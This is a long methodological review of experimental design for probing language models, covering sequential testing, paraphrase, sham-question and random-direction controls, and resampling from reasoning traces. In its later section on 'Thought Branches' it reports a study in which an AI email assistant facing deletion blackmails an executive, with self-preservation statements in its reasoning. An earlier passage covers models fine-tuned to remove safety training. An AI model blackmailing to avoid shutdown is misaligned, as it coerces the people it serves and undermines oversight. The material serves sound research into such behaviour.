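Group sequential tests allow early checks by using a stricter significance threshold. In Pocock's method, developed for clinical trials, a study with five planned checks uses a threshold of about 0.016 at each one, which keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. Keeping 80% power in the single-request example raises the maximum sample by 23%, from 1,250 to about 1,540 outputs per condition. If the true shift is five points, the study has a 15% chance of stopping at the first check, after about 310 outputs per condition. When a study stops early for significance, its estimate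 tends to be too large, for the same reason as in a small study.

*Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to 1,000 pairs of models from a vision-language leaderboard. When the models differed by more than two points, the method usually used at most 40% of the questions. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, it typically used the full set without a conclusive result. A survey, *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), also notes that close comparisons may need almost the whole benchmark. Someone looking for a small probe effect therefore can't count on stopping early.

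Arviv and colleagues list other reasons to stop, including a sufficiently precise estimate, a difference within an equivalence margin, and futility, meaning the study is unlikely to find a meaningful difference even if it continues. A futility rule is especially useful when a probe may have no effect, because without the rule, a study of such a probe would nearly always run to its maximum sample size. Their method assumes independent observations and a number of checks fixed in advance. In a probe study, each batch should use new requests and wordings, since repeating the same ones does not add independent evidence about the average effect.

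Anytime-valid tests go further and allow a check after every output. They work like a bet against the hypothesis that the probe has no effect. For the confidence question, the researcher could start with one unit of play money. Whenever the probed and unprobed runs in a pair disagree, the researcher bets half the current amount that the probed run is the one that approves. A win multiplies the money by 1.5 and a loss by 0.5. If the question has no effect on the approval rate, wins and losses are equally likely and the money stays the same on average. The probability that it ever reaches 20 units is then at most 1 in 20, so the researcher can stop as soon as it does and report an increase at the 5% level.

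Under ideal coupling, every disagreement is a win. Staking half the current total each time turns one unit into 25.6 after eight wins, which takes about 160 pairs on average. With independent runs, 44% of the disagreements are losses, so staking half would eventually lose nearly everything. The best stake is then about an eighth of the total, and reaching 20 units typically takes about 1,000 pairs.

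Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, use a more flexible version in which a small neural network learns from earlier batches how to bet. The researcher can also set a tolerance below which the test ignores shifts. The team fine-tuned three models to remove their safety training, then compared the toxicity of the altered and original models' outputs. With up to 2,000 samples, the test detected the change in almost 80% of cases even for the altered versions of Llama 3 that were closest to the original. Fine-tuning may shift a model's behavior much more than a single question does, so these sample sizes are only a rough guide for probes.

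Richter and colleagues also ran their test on two sets of outputs from the same unaltered model, generated with different seeds, and the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time. A probe researcher can make the same check by splitting unprobed runs into two groups and running the full analysis on them before collecting any probed runs.

The stopping rule protects against false alarms only if the researcher fixes it and the main comparison before seeing the results. *A validity-guided workflow* recommends preregistration, which means publishing the plan beforehand. The plan should name the model version, temperature, wordings, analysis, and one or a few main comparisons. For the confidence question, it could specify 120 requests, 25 wordings, one run per combination in each condition, and a single test of the average shift in approval after all 6,000 runs.

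## How can a probe's own effect be told from the effect of any change to the input?

If the model approves more often after the confidence question than sampling noise can explain, something in the probed condition caused the change, but it may not have been the topic of confidence. The question also makes the input longer, adds a turn to the conversation and has the model write a digit before it decides. A question about something else might have had the same effect.

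Comparing probed runs with unprobed runs is enough if a researcher only wants to know whether asking for ratings disturbs a monitoring system, because the cause of the disturbance doesn't matter for that question. But a researcher who claims that thinking about confidence makes the model more willing to approve has to rule out other explanations, including that any change to the input would have the same effect.

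Yang and colleagues use a term from causal inference and call a prompt edit a compound treatment, because it bundles the variable of interest with the words that express it. For example, a prompt can present a patient as female through pronouns or through an explicit statement, and the two may affect the model differently. One remedy is to narrow the edit. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, swapped patients' gender and first name together in its main comparison, then changed each alone. Yang and colleagues instead keep the compound edit and compare its effect with that of an edit that shouldn't matter.

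### Four control conditions

| Control | What it helps rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated unprobed runs | Random token choice | Whether any change to the input would have the same effect |
| Paraphrase with the same amount of editing | General sensitivity to wording | Effects of an extra turn or of answering a question |
| Sham question with the same length, position and answer format | Effects of answering any such question | Whether closely related questions would do the same |
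| Random activation direction of equal size | Disruption from any change of that size to the activations | Whether similar directions would do the same |

The minimum control is to repeat runs without the probe. *EQUITRIAGE* sent 500 patient descriptions to Gemini 3 Flash twice with identical settings, including a requested temperature of zero, to measure how often the answer changed when the input did not. This measures the remaining noise whether or not the service applies the requested temperature.

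The other controls divide a probe's effect into parts. Suppose the researcher replaces the confidence question with "How long is this request, from 0 to 9?" and the approval rate rises from 0.70 to 0.73. An unrelated rating question then produces three points of the confidence question's five-point increase, so only the remaining two can be attributed to asking about confidence in particular.

### Gender swaps and paraphrases

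Yang and colleagues used the paraphrase control on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice medical questions. They selected 919 questions about diagnosis in which the patient's gender should not matter, swapped every gendered term, and counted how often the answer changed. For comparison, they had GPT-5.2 paraphrase one random sentence of each question, changing about the same share of tokens as the gender swap did.

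An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of questions after the gender swap and on 14.1% after a paraphrase, which served as the control. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), so the 14.9% rate does not show how often the model's diagnosis depends on the patient's gender.

A 70-billion-parameter version changed its answers less often, on 7.4% of questions after a gender swap and 6.0% after a paraphrase. The difference between the two edits was significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.038), as was the difference in JSD (p = 0.016), but neither would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for the experiment's four tests. The larger model may therefore have some specific sensitivity to gender, but most of its changed answers would probably have appeared with any edit of that size.

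The paraphrase has to match the probe in size because larger edits change more answers. When Yang and colleagues increased the share of tokens that a paraphrase changed from 5% to 60%, the flip rate of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 6% to 14% on one yes-or-no question about patients and from 5% to 13% on another. Comparing a gender swap that changes 3% of the tokens with a paraphrase that changes 20% would therefore understate the effect of the swap, and using a paraphrase much smaller than the probe would overstate the probe's effect.

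To match the sizes, they counted the token insertions, deletions and substitutions in the targeted edit and divided by the length of the original. GPT-5.2 then had up to 50 attempts to write a paraphrase within half a percentage point of that figure. If it failed, they normally used the closest attempt that fell short of the target. For targets of up to 5%, 153 of 157 paraphrases were within the tolerance. For targets above 20%, only 43 of 196 were, and the rest fell short by 27 percentage points on average.

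If a request has 60 tokens and the confidence question adds 15, the matching paraphrase would change 25% of the request's tokens. This paraphrase would show whether a five-point shift is large for an edit of that size. However, a sham question is a closer match for this probe because it also adds a turn after the request and leaves the request itself unchanged.

### The MedPerturb reanalysis

Yang and colleagues next applied the control to a published result. Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) had used the MedPerturb dataset to report that changes in gender and writing style affect models' medical decisions more than those of human experts. The reanalysis used 100 patient descriptions and two Llama 3.1 models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. For each patient, the models judged whether self-care at home was enough, whether the patient needed a clinic or emergency visit, and whether the patient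 needed resources such as laboratory tests.

The four targeted changes were swapping the patient's gender, removing all signs of gender, adding uncertain language such as "maybe", and adding colourful language such as exclamations. Comparing each change with matched paraphrases on three questions, two models and five measures of change made 120 tests. Only five were significant after a Bonferroni correction, all of them for colourful language in the smaller model. On the question about self-care, colourful language changed the answer 17 percentage points more often than the paraphrases did.

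The five positive results are unlikely to be due to chance, because 120 tests at the corrected threshold of about 0.004 would produce only half a false positive on average. The measured effects may be somewhat too large, though, since some of the paraphrases changed less text than the colourful versions did. Yang and colleagues doubt that this explains the effect, because half of these paraphrases reached at least 97% of their target. The negative results are weaker evidence, since 100 descriptions give little power to detect an effect only slightly larger than that of the paraphrases.

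Because the test found so little, Yang and colleagues checked whether it could detect anything. They swapped the patient's gender and asked, "Is this patient male?" The answer changed in 87% of cases for the smaller model and 96% for the larger one, far more often than after paraphrases, and all five measures were significant. As a negative check, they asked the same question after making the patient one year older. The larger model showed no significant effect. In the smaller one, four of the five measures were not significant and the fifth barely was (p = 0.046). These checks show that the procedure detects a very large effect and rarely finds one where none should exist, but not how well it detects small effects.

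A researcher could run the same two checks on the confidence question. For the positive check, a message telling the model to decline should lower the approval rate far more than a sham question does. For the negative check, a second sham question should have about the same effect as the first.

### Sampling noise is a lower bar

Yang and colleagues also tested the four targeted changes against sampling noise alone, using the permutation test on ten answers per prompt described earlier. They treated each combination of change, question and model as one cell, which gave 24 cells:

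| Change | Cells above sampling noise | Cells also above the paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Gender swapped | 2 of 6 | 0 |
| Gender removed | 0 of 6 | 0 |
| Uncertain language | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| Colourful language | 6 of 6 | 2 |

Fourteen cells exceeded sampling noise, but only 2 of them passed the paraphrase comparison. A researcher who had just repeated the original prompts would have reported 14 effects instead of 2.

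However, Yang and colleagues caution that the paraphrases may not be the only cause of the drop from 14 to 2. The noise test used sampled answers, while the paraphrase comparison used next-token probabilities and majority votes over three answers. The noise test also checked only whether the original and altered prompts gave different answers at all, while the paraphrase comparison checked whether the targeted change moved the answers further than a paraphrase did on average, which is harder to show. Yang and colleagues don't try to separate these causes.

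A researcher could make the comparison cleaner by drawing the same number of answers to the original, the probed version and the paraphrase, then running the same test on each pair. If the effect of paraphrasing also exceeded sampling noise in most cells, that would be direct evidence that the model is sensitive to wording in general.

### A small effect that survives

The control doesn't remove every small effect. In the earlier biography experiment, which used the Bias-in-Bios dataset, a shift of 0.49 in log-odds remained after Yang and colleagues subtracted the log-odds for the paraphrased biography from those for the gender-swapped one. The shift was about as large when they replaced the paraphrases with an irrelevant added sentence, when they tested a separate set of 1,724 biographies, and when they used the smaller Qwen3-8B.

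One reason for this success is the larger sample, 4,472 biographies compared with 100 patients in MedPerturb. Another is that the analysis tracked whether each effect was positive or negative. A paraphrase may raise or lower the log-odds of "professor", but there is no obvious reason for the direction to depend on gender, so the effects of paraphrasing tend to cancel out while the effect of gender adds up.

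The same can happen with the confidence question. Suppose the question adds 0.25 to the log-odds of approval on every request, while paraphrases add 0.25 on half of the requests and subtract 0.25 on the other half. The changes are typically about the same size in both conditions, so a test based on the JSD might find no difference. The average signed change does differ, since it is 0.25 for the question and zero for the paraphrases.

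This weakens one of Yang and colleagues' negative results. DiscrimEval tests for discrimination by having models make yes-or-no decisions about people in 70 scenarios. With Llama 3.1 70B, describing the person as Black instead of white raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average. Yet neither this change nor any of 13 others in race, gender or age differed significantly in effect from matched paraphrases on any of the five measures. Since none of those measures records whether the model moved towards "yes" or "no", the result shows only that the model's output did not change detectably more than it did after paraphrasing. It leaves open whether the paraphrases also pushed the model consistently towards "yes".

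### Paraphrases that change the meaning

A paraphrase baseline can hide a real effect if the paraphrases change the meaning of the text. A change in meaning can justify a different answer, so these paraphrases raise the baseline that the probe's effect has to exceed. If faithful paraphrases typically shift the approval rate by two points and careless ones by six, the confidence question's five-point shift will exceed the first baseline but not the second.

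Some of Yang and colleagues' paraphrases have this problem. One patient writes that their arms sometimes ache after a sneeze and asks whether to worry. The paraphrase that matches the gender swap only replaces "somewhat" with "fairly". In the one that matches the colourful version, which is several times as long as the original, the patient adds that the pain is "more of an ache than a sharp stab" and asks whether to "consider this urgent". Either addition could reasonably affect a decision about whether the patient needs care.

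Yang and colleagues acknowledge that no rewording of a medical description is guaranteed to keep its meaning. They reply that altered meanings make their tests conservative, and that a null result should be read as "indistinguishable from the baseline", not necessarily as "no effect". This is fair, but it means the reanalysis can't establish that models ignore gender or style.

The objection is weaker for gender than for style, because paraphrases that match a gender swap often change only a word or two. The gender changes also did not exceed a second baseline, which kept the original wording and added the sentence "A family member came with me to the appointment." Changed meanings in the paraphrases can't explain that result, although the added sentence is not entirely neutral in a triage decision either. Uncertain language exceeded the second baseline on some tests, but it also changed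 much more text than one added sentence. It could have an effect of its own that the long paraphrases hid, or the model could be reacting to the larger edit.

### Sham questions

A good sham question for the confidence example would come at the same point in the conversation, be about the same length and also ask for a digit from 0 to 9, but be unrelated to confidence or approval. Such a question can still have a substantial effect. Martorell and Bianchi found that a neutral question changed their readouts as much as a question about the model's own state did.

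Safder, Gull and colleagues (2026), in *FinPersona-Bench*, used a sham message in a simulated stock market. Claude Sonnet 4.6 managed a portfolio for 200 trading days under one of three sets of instructions. In one condition, it received a reminder of its goal every day. In another, it received a legal notice of the same length in the same position, which said that past performance doesn't guarantee future results. The table shows the average gap between the share of the portfolio in cash and the share that the instructions implied, over five runs each:

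| Instructions | No message | Legal notice | Reminder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursue growth | 0.188 | 0.191 | 0.300 |
| Preserve capital | 0.903 | 0.950 | 0.730 |
| Balance the two | 0.409 | 0.454 | 0.394 |

The legal notice made the gap slightly larger under all three sets of instructions. The reminder widened it for the growth investor and narrowed it for the cautious one, which a general effect of extra text would not easily explain. For the balanced investor, the reminder narrowed the gap by 0.015 compared with no message but by 0.060 compared with the legal notice, so using a sham as the control can make a probe's specific effect look larger as well as smaller. These estimates are rough, though, because each condition had five runs.

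Researchers can also separate the effect of length from the effect of content. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026) replaces a model's earlier replies with neutral text to study how they influence its later ones. A short replacement removes the content but also shortens the conversation. A second version therefore repeats the neutral text until it has as many words as the original reply. Comparing the results of the short and long replacements measures the effect of length, although repeated text is unusual and might have its own effect.

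The same control works for readouts. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a reminder meant to stop them from seeing correlations that don't exist, and compared it with a general instruction of similar length. Both changed activation features related to text structure and following instructions, but only the reminder substantially increased features related to analysis and causal reasoning. Without the general instruction for comparison, a researcher might have attributed all of these changes to the reminder's content.

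A sham fails as a control if it contains some of what it should leave out. "Is there any reason to hesitate over this request?" would be a poor control for a confidence question, because it also raises doubt. If both questions shifted approval by five points, the researcher might wrongly conclude that the topic of confidence had no effect.

A similar problem arose in research on whether scientists publish more after they start using language models. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) reports that a placebo that assigned fake adoption dates picked out real adopters 1.3 to 1.5 times as often as it should have. The placebo group could therefore show part of the real effect, so a match between the two groups would not prove that the effect was absent.

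### Random activation directions

The usual sham for an activation intervention is a random vector with the same norm (length) as the steering vector. In the best case, it has almost no effect. *Latent Introspection* (2026) tested whether a model can tell that researchers have added a concept to its activations. Adding a concept raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" by an average of 21.1 percentage points, while random vectors of the same norm raised it by 0.24 points. Under one of the 16 prompts, however, random vectors raised it by 10.9 points, compared with 45.1 for real concepts, so the sham's effect can depend on the prompt.

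Steering a model in a random direction can change its outputs. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards or away from outputs categorised as "social". At one steering strength, a random direction lowered the rate of such outputs by 6.6 points. Compared with that random direction, steering towards "social" raised the rate by 23.7 points and steering away lowered it by 17.8. Compared with no steering, the rise was 17.1 points and the fall was 24.4, so which of the two looks stronger depends on the control. The paper tested only one random direction, which it describes as a limited control.

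A random direction may disrupt a model without producing the behaviour under study. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) took activations from a robot-control model performing one task and inserted them while it performed another. This could make the model perform the first task instead. Random directions of the same norm lowered success on the second task from 95% to 30% in one set of tasks and from 92% to 0% in another, but did not make the model perform the first task. Measuring only failures would therefore not have distinguished the inserted activations from noise. Researchers should measure the specific behaviour that the intervention is meant to produce.

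Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) argue in *SteerCheck* that vectors with the same norm may not be equally strong, because a model is more sensitive to some directions than to others. They instead adjusted each vector until it changed the next-token probabilities on unrelated prompts by the same amount, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence. They tested a vector meant to make Qwen3-14B less likely to go along with users' mistakes. After this adjustment, random directions still produced an average of 26.5% of the vector's effect, but none of the 320 tested had as large an effect as the vector.

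This doesn't show that the vector is the only one that works. A model's activations have so many dimensions that a random direction is almost always close to perpendicular to the vector under test. Luo and colleagues also tried directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.3 to the vector, which are still fairly different from it, and these had 73% of its effect. This result comes from one behaviour at one layer of one model.

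A stricter control builds the sham vector from the same examples as the real one. The real vector is the average difference between paired examples with and without the behaviour. The control swaps the members of randomly chosen pairs before averaging. Luo and colleagues found that a quarter of these shuffled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 to the real vector. Four of the 320 had a larger effect than the real vector, which did not pass this comparison at their strict threshold of 0.01. They note that this failure is not evidence that the real vector has no specific effect, because some of the controls contained much of the direction being tested.

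The number of random directions also matters because it sets the smallest possible p-value, as the number of shuffles does in a permutation test. With 20 directions, that minimum is 1/21, or 0.048. Martorell and Bianchi used 20 in two models, and half of their eight steering effects were larger than the effect of every random direction.

Neither kind of control shows that a vector produces the intended behaviour for the intended reason. Luo and colleagues therefore steered two models on questions where the user was wrong and on matching questions where the user was right. Steering improved results under both scoring methods when the user was wrong, but in three of the four combinations of model and scoring method it worsened results when the user was right. This suggests a general tendency to contradict the user, which comparisons with random directions would not have revealed.

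### Testing the difference itself

Testing whether a probe has a specific effect requires comparing it directly with its control. Testing each separately against unprobed runs can mislead, because one result may be significant and the other not even when the two effects are similar. Suppose the confidence question raises approval by 5 points and the sham question by 3, each with a standard error of 2.1 points. The first result is significant (p = 0.017) and the second is not (p = 0.15). But the effects differ by only 2 points, and if that difference also has a standard error of about 2.1 points, its p-value is 0.34. The data therefore provide little evidence that asking about confidence has an effect beyond that of the sham question.

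*Venn Diagrams May Indicate Erroneous Statistical Reasoning in Transcriptomics* gives the example of p-values of 0.009 and 0.011. With a threshold of 0.01, only the first is significant, although the evidence is almost the same. The article *Interaction effect* also points out that a non-significant result for a control does not prove that the control had no effect.

The mistake is common in other fields. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether a treatment affects males and females differently. Only 29% of the analyses tested the difference between the two effects, and most of the others only checked which effects were significant. *Claims of sex-dependent effects in the behavioral and brain sciences* found the same error behind the claims in the titles of 111 of 200 articles.

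The MedQA results don't show that the larger model is more sensitive to gender than the smaller one, even though the gender swap had a significant effect beyond paraphrasing only in the larger model. The excess flip rates were 1.4 points in the larger model and 0.8 in the smaller one, a difference of 0.6. If the two results are independent, the reported p-values imply a standard error of roughly 1.5 points for that difference.

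Two significant results don't show that two effects are equal, either. In another reanalysis, Yang and colleagues tested whether GPT-2 Large, an old, small model, refused pain treatment more often to patients of some races and genders. Five of 28 comparisons between groups were significant, and in four of those five, the matched paraphrase also had a significant effect. This casts doubt on the claim of racial bias, but the effect of race could still be larger than the effect of paraphrasing, or go in the opposite direction. Their follow-up analysis is more informative because it subtracts the paraphrase result from the race result for each patient. After this subtraction, none of the six comparisons across three models showed significantly more refusals for Black or Asian patients than for white patients, though each comparison used only 50 patient descriptions.

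To test the confidence question's own effect directly, the researcher compares probed runs with sham runs on the same requests. The unprobed runs cancel out of this comparison because their results would be subtracted from both sides, but the researcher still needs them to measure how much either question changes the model's usual behaviour.

Comparing the confidence question directly with the sham question usually takes more data, because the effect specific to confidence may be only part of the total. If the sham question raises approval from 0.70 to 0.73 and the confidence question raises it to 0.75, detecting the two-point difference between them on a single request takes about 7,550 outputs per condition, compared with 1,250 for the full five-point shift. A study that claims an effect of confidence in particular should base its sample size on the smaller difference.

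## What have controlled experiments found when models are questioned or altered?

Of the studies discussed here, Martorell and Bianchi's is the closest to the confidence-question example, because they had models rate themselves from 0 to 9 and included a sham question. However, they measured activations and ratings, while the example concerns a later decision. Other experiments have measured a model's next answer, or the action it takes after a long chain of reasoning.

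### Asking a model to rate its own state

Martorell and Bianchi tested eight models from the LLaMA, Gemma and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model held 100 ten-turn conversations with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which played the user, on topics from sourdough baking to a rough performance review. After each of the model's responses, the researchers added a rating question, recorded the result and then deleted the question.

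They took one readout at the token where the model begins its answer to the question, and another for comparison where it begins its next response in the original conversation, after an ordinary user message. Both come at the same kind of position and follow the same earlier turns, so only the last user message differs.

Asking a model about its state shifted the readout by a median of 3.1 standard deviations across 32 combinations of model and state. The standard deviation is that of readouts after ordinary messages, so a typical shift took the average readout well outside its usual range. Asking about the length of the model's last response also produced a median shift of 3.1. Four other questions, such as how formal the response was or how happy the user seemed, had medians of at least 2.8. Asking about feelings therefore can't explain most of the shift. The shared format is a more likely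 cause, since all six questions interrupted the conversation to request a single number. The study used only one template, so it doesn't show which part of the format matters.

Averaging over models can hide large effects. The question about focus lowered the focus readout by 4.8 standard deviations in LLaMA 3B and raised it by 3.8 in Gemma 27B. Across all eight models, the readout fell by 1.1 on average.

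Readouts after the question also carried much less information about the conversation. When no rating question came between two consecutive responses, the readouts at the start of each had a median correlation of 0.50. The readout after the question about the model's state had a correlation of only 0.12 with the readout after the ordinary message. For the question about length, the correlation was 0.15. Readouts after the question typically varied only a fifth as much between conversations as those after ordinary messages, so different conversations ended up with nearly the same score.

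A later question can't alter the activations of an earlier response, because these models compute each token's activations only from that token and the ones before it. The model can still draw on those earlier activations through attention, although Martorell and Bianchi found no strong evidence that it does so when choosing a rating.

### Ratings without sampling noise

A sampled digit would have added noise to every rating. Martorell and Bianchi instead calculated the expected rating from the next-token probabilities:

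r = Σ_i i × p(i)

Here i runs from 0 to 9, and p(i) is the probability of digit i divided by the total probability of all ten digits. In one conversation, LLaMA 8B answered "5" and its expected rating was 5.29. A slightly different conversation might also produce a 5 but have an expected rating of 4.8, and the digit alone would not show the difference. For wellbeing, the expected rating had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the readout after the question, compared with 0.35 for greedy digits and 0.31 for sampled ones.

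This method removes sampling noise from the rating but not from the conversation before it. The researchers generated each conversation once, at temperature 0.8, and a second attempt at the same topic would have gone differently. Their confidence intervals resample topics, so they include this noise but don't separate it from real differences between topics. The researchers also used one wording for each state and ran every model in a compressed 4-bit form, and the intervals don't account for the effect of either choice.

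Over all 32 combinations, the readout before the question explained 1.0% of the variance in expected ratings, and the later readout, taken after the question, explained 8.4%. The readout after the question about length also predicted the rating of the model's state poorly, although that question had shifted the readout just as far. The later readout may track the ratings more closely because it comes from the same forward pass that produces the rating, and so may partly reflect the number the model is about to give. Martorell and Bianchi acknowledge this possibility.

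### Steering against random directions

To test whether the ratings depend on the readout directions, Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along them. Changing from negative to positive steering moved the rating in the expected direction in 25 of 32 combinations, by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points depending on the state. In the two smallest LLaMA models, they also steered along 20 random directions of the same norm. The table shows the change in rating, in points:

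| State | LLaMA 3B, readout direction | LLaMA 3B, largest random effect | LLaMA 1B, readout direction | LLaMA 1B, largest random effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wellbeing | 0.41 | 0.85 | 5.17 | 2.61 |
| Interest | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 3.83 |
| Focus | 2.77 | 0.70 | −0.03 | 3.96 |
| Impulsivity | 1.53 | 1.27 | 1.28 | 2.81 |

In the main analysis, steering had a statistically significant effect on LLaMA 1B's ratings of interest and impulsivity. But at least 11 of the 20 random directions used as a control moved each rating further, so the effects could come from disturbing a small model in almost any direction. The other six models had no such control, so their significant effects are weaker evidence.

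The researchers also varied where in the text they steered LLaMA 3B, and found that the same vector's effect on the rating depended on which tokens it altered. Steering only during the response before the question moved the readout in that response by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed the rating. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect.

### Testing whether the effect lasts

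Martorell and Bianchi deleted each question and rating before the next turn, so their study can't show whether asking for a rating changes a model's later behaviour. Even a large shift in activations doesn't necessarily change what a model does later. Martorell and Bianchi cite work by Hefan Zhang and colleagues in which removing a request for confidence from a multiple-choice prompt barely changed the answer probabilities of instruction-tuned models.

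A resampling experiment could test for lasting effects with the same recorded conversations:

1. Cut each conversation after one of the model's responses and make four copies.
2. Leave the first copy unchanged. Add the question about the model's state and a newly sampled rating to the second, and the question about length with its rating to the third. In the fourth, ask about the model's state, then delete the question and rating.
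3. Add the recorded next user message to every copy and draw several responses from each at the same temperature, alternating between copies.
4. Score the responses on a measure chosen in advance, such as whether the model approves a request in that message.
5. Repeat the procedure with other wordings of both questions.

Comparing the second copy with the first gives the total effect of leaving the question and rating in the conversation. Comparing the second with the third gives the part that depends on asking about the model's state. The fourth copy ends up with the same input as the first, so any difference beyond sampling noise would point to a fault in the software. The researcher could separate the question's effect from the rating's by writing the same rating, such as 5, into every conversation.

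To follow the effect over several turns, experimenters can either replay the recorded user messages or simulate the user. Replaying keeps the copies comparable, but the messages may stop making sense as the model's responses change. A simulated user is more realistic because it can react to each response, but it adds its own sampling noise and may amplify a small early difference.

The 100 existing conversations might not be enough. Suppose the difference between the two questions' effects varies between conversations with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, as assumed earlier for requests. With 100 conversations, the minimum detectable effect can't fall below 2.8 points, however many responses and wordings the researcher adds. Detecting a two-point difference would take at least 196 conversations.

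### Resampling from inside the reasoning

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) resampled from points within a model's reasoning. They used a scenario in which a company's AI email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. In some runs, the model blackmails him. If its reasoning includes a sentence such as "My primary goal is survival", a reader of that one trace could easily conclude that a wish to survive caused the blackmail.

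A single trace can't show whether a sentence led the model to blackmail, because the model might have done so without it. The researchers cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times. They kept the continuations whose first sentence clearly differed in meaning from the original. They then measured the original sentence's importance as the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the distribution of actions in these continuations and the distribution of actions that followed the original sentence. They did this for 20 traces from each of four reasoning models at temperature 0.7, using another model to classify the actions.

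Removing a sentence once may not remove the idea, because the model can express it again later. When the researchers ignored this, all kinds of sentences seemed about equally important. They then resampled repeatedly until nothing similar appeared in the rest of the trace. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared after one to four rounds, and removing them changed the distribution of actions only slightly (a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003), while removing sentences that formed a plan had a larger effect.

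For a model that approves 70% of requests, a divergence of 0.001 to 0.003 corresponds to a shift of roughly 2 to 3.5 percentage points. Sampling noise alone can produce a divergence this large, since two sets of 100 approve-or-decline outputs from the same distribution diverge by about 0.01 on average. The result is therefore not evidence that the statements drive blackmail, but it doesn't rule out a small effect. Macar and colleagues also caution that a goal could influence the network without appearing in the text.

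They next tested whether researchers can change a model's behavior by inserting sentences into its reasoning that express doubt, ethical concerns or similar hesitations. Some sentences were handwritten, and others came from a different model or from the same model in another context. For comparison, they had the model generate many possible next sentences at the same point and chose ones with the intended meaning. The handwritten sentences and those taken from elsewhere barely changed the rate of blackmail, while those the model generated at that point sometimes reduced it by up to 100%.

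The researchers also had each insertion's immediate effect classified from the 128 characters on either side:

| Source of the inserted sentence | Blackmail, no effect | Blackmail, change of plan | Whistleblowing, no effect | Whistleblowing, change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% |
| Another model | 26.1% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% |
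| Resampled at that point | 11.4% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% |

In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the immediate plan only slightly more often than handwritten ones. The two kinds of sentence differed more in how often the model ignored them. A change of plan within 128 characters also doesn't necessarily change the final action, so these figures can't explain why the rates of blackmail differed so much.

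The model computes its continuation from the text, so the advantage must come from what the chosen sentences say, how well they fit the context, or both, rather than from resampling revealing a hidden intention. For example, "However, that's speculative" is a criticism of the plan just before it, while "But I'm not sure" could refer to anything. The researchers matched meanings using sentence embeddings, which would not remove such differences.

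Resampled sentences had no such advantage in mathematics. In problems from the MATH dataset, they had no immediate effect 32.3% of the time, compared with 9.2% for handwritten ones. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in mathematics depend less on context. At least in decisions like those studied, a null result from a handwritten sentence is weak evidence that an idea doesn't matter. If a researcher wrote "I am very confident" into the model's reasoning and the approval rate stayed at 0.70, the model's own expressions of confidence could still affect that rate.

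### Many samples of one sentence or one sample of many

To study how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, Macar and colleagues generated 500 traces for each pairing of résumé and applicant name, then resampled only once from each sentence. They grouped similar sentences and averaged within each group to get stable estimates. This design covers far more of the variation between traces than drawing 100 continuations from each sentence of 20 traces.

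For one résumé, sentences like "He's bilingual in English and Spanish" lowered the chance of an interview by 5.9 percentage points. For another, reminders that the question was whether to interview the candidate raised it by 7.5 points. These effects are among the largest of the 32 groups of sentences for each résumé, so they probably overstate the true effects, much as significant results from small studies do.

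In a third experiment, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. The researchers chose 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points. For each question, they selected one reasoning trace that gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They copied increasingly long parts of the trace into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations for each length. The rate of the hinted answer generally rose gradually as more of the trace was included, which suggests that the hint slightly biased many steps rather than corrupting a single one.

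However, almost any trace that ends in answer B should make B more likely as the model receives more of the trace. Traces that reached the same wrong answer without a hint would be a better baseline, because only the difference between the two sets of traces could be due to the hint.

All three experiments measured the final answer or action, not behaviour in later turns. The blackmail results also come from one main scenario and only from traces that ended in blackmail, so they show which sentences matter in those traces but not what first leads the model towards blackmail.

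### A pull towards "yes"

A similar problem arises when researchers alter a model's activations and then ask the model about the change. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B during one sentence, then asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. They read the scores of "YES" and "NO" directly, so sampling noise played no part. Without an injection, "YES" scored 3.96 below "NO". They counted a detection whenever the score of "YES" relative to "NO" rose above this baseline. By this measure, the model was right 97.3% of the time with the strongest injection at the first layer.

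They then made the same injections but asked unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. In the strongest condition, the score of "YES" relative to "NO" rose by 3.19 for the question about injected thoughts and by 3.22 for the unrelated questions. Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the two shifts differed by only 0.01 on average. The injections had made "YES" more likely whatever the question, and the apparent detection disappeared. Even a rise of 3.19 would leave the average score of "YES" below that of "NO", so a study of greedy answers could have missed the shift.

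This affects how researchers should interpret other controls. Suppose an intervention adds 3 to the score of "yes" on every question. If "no" leads by 2 on "Did anything change?" and by 7 on "Is this sentence in French?", only the greedy answer to the first question will flip. A researcher might conclude that the model had detected the intervention, although the score of "yes" rose equally on both questions. Researchers can avoid this mistake by reading the scores, as Hahami and colleagues did, or by using control questions on which the model is as uncertain as on the first.

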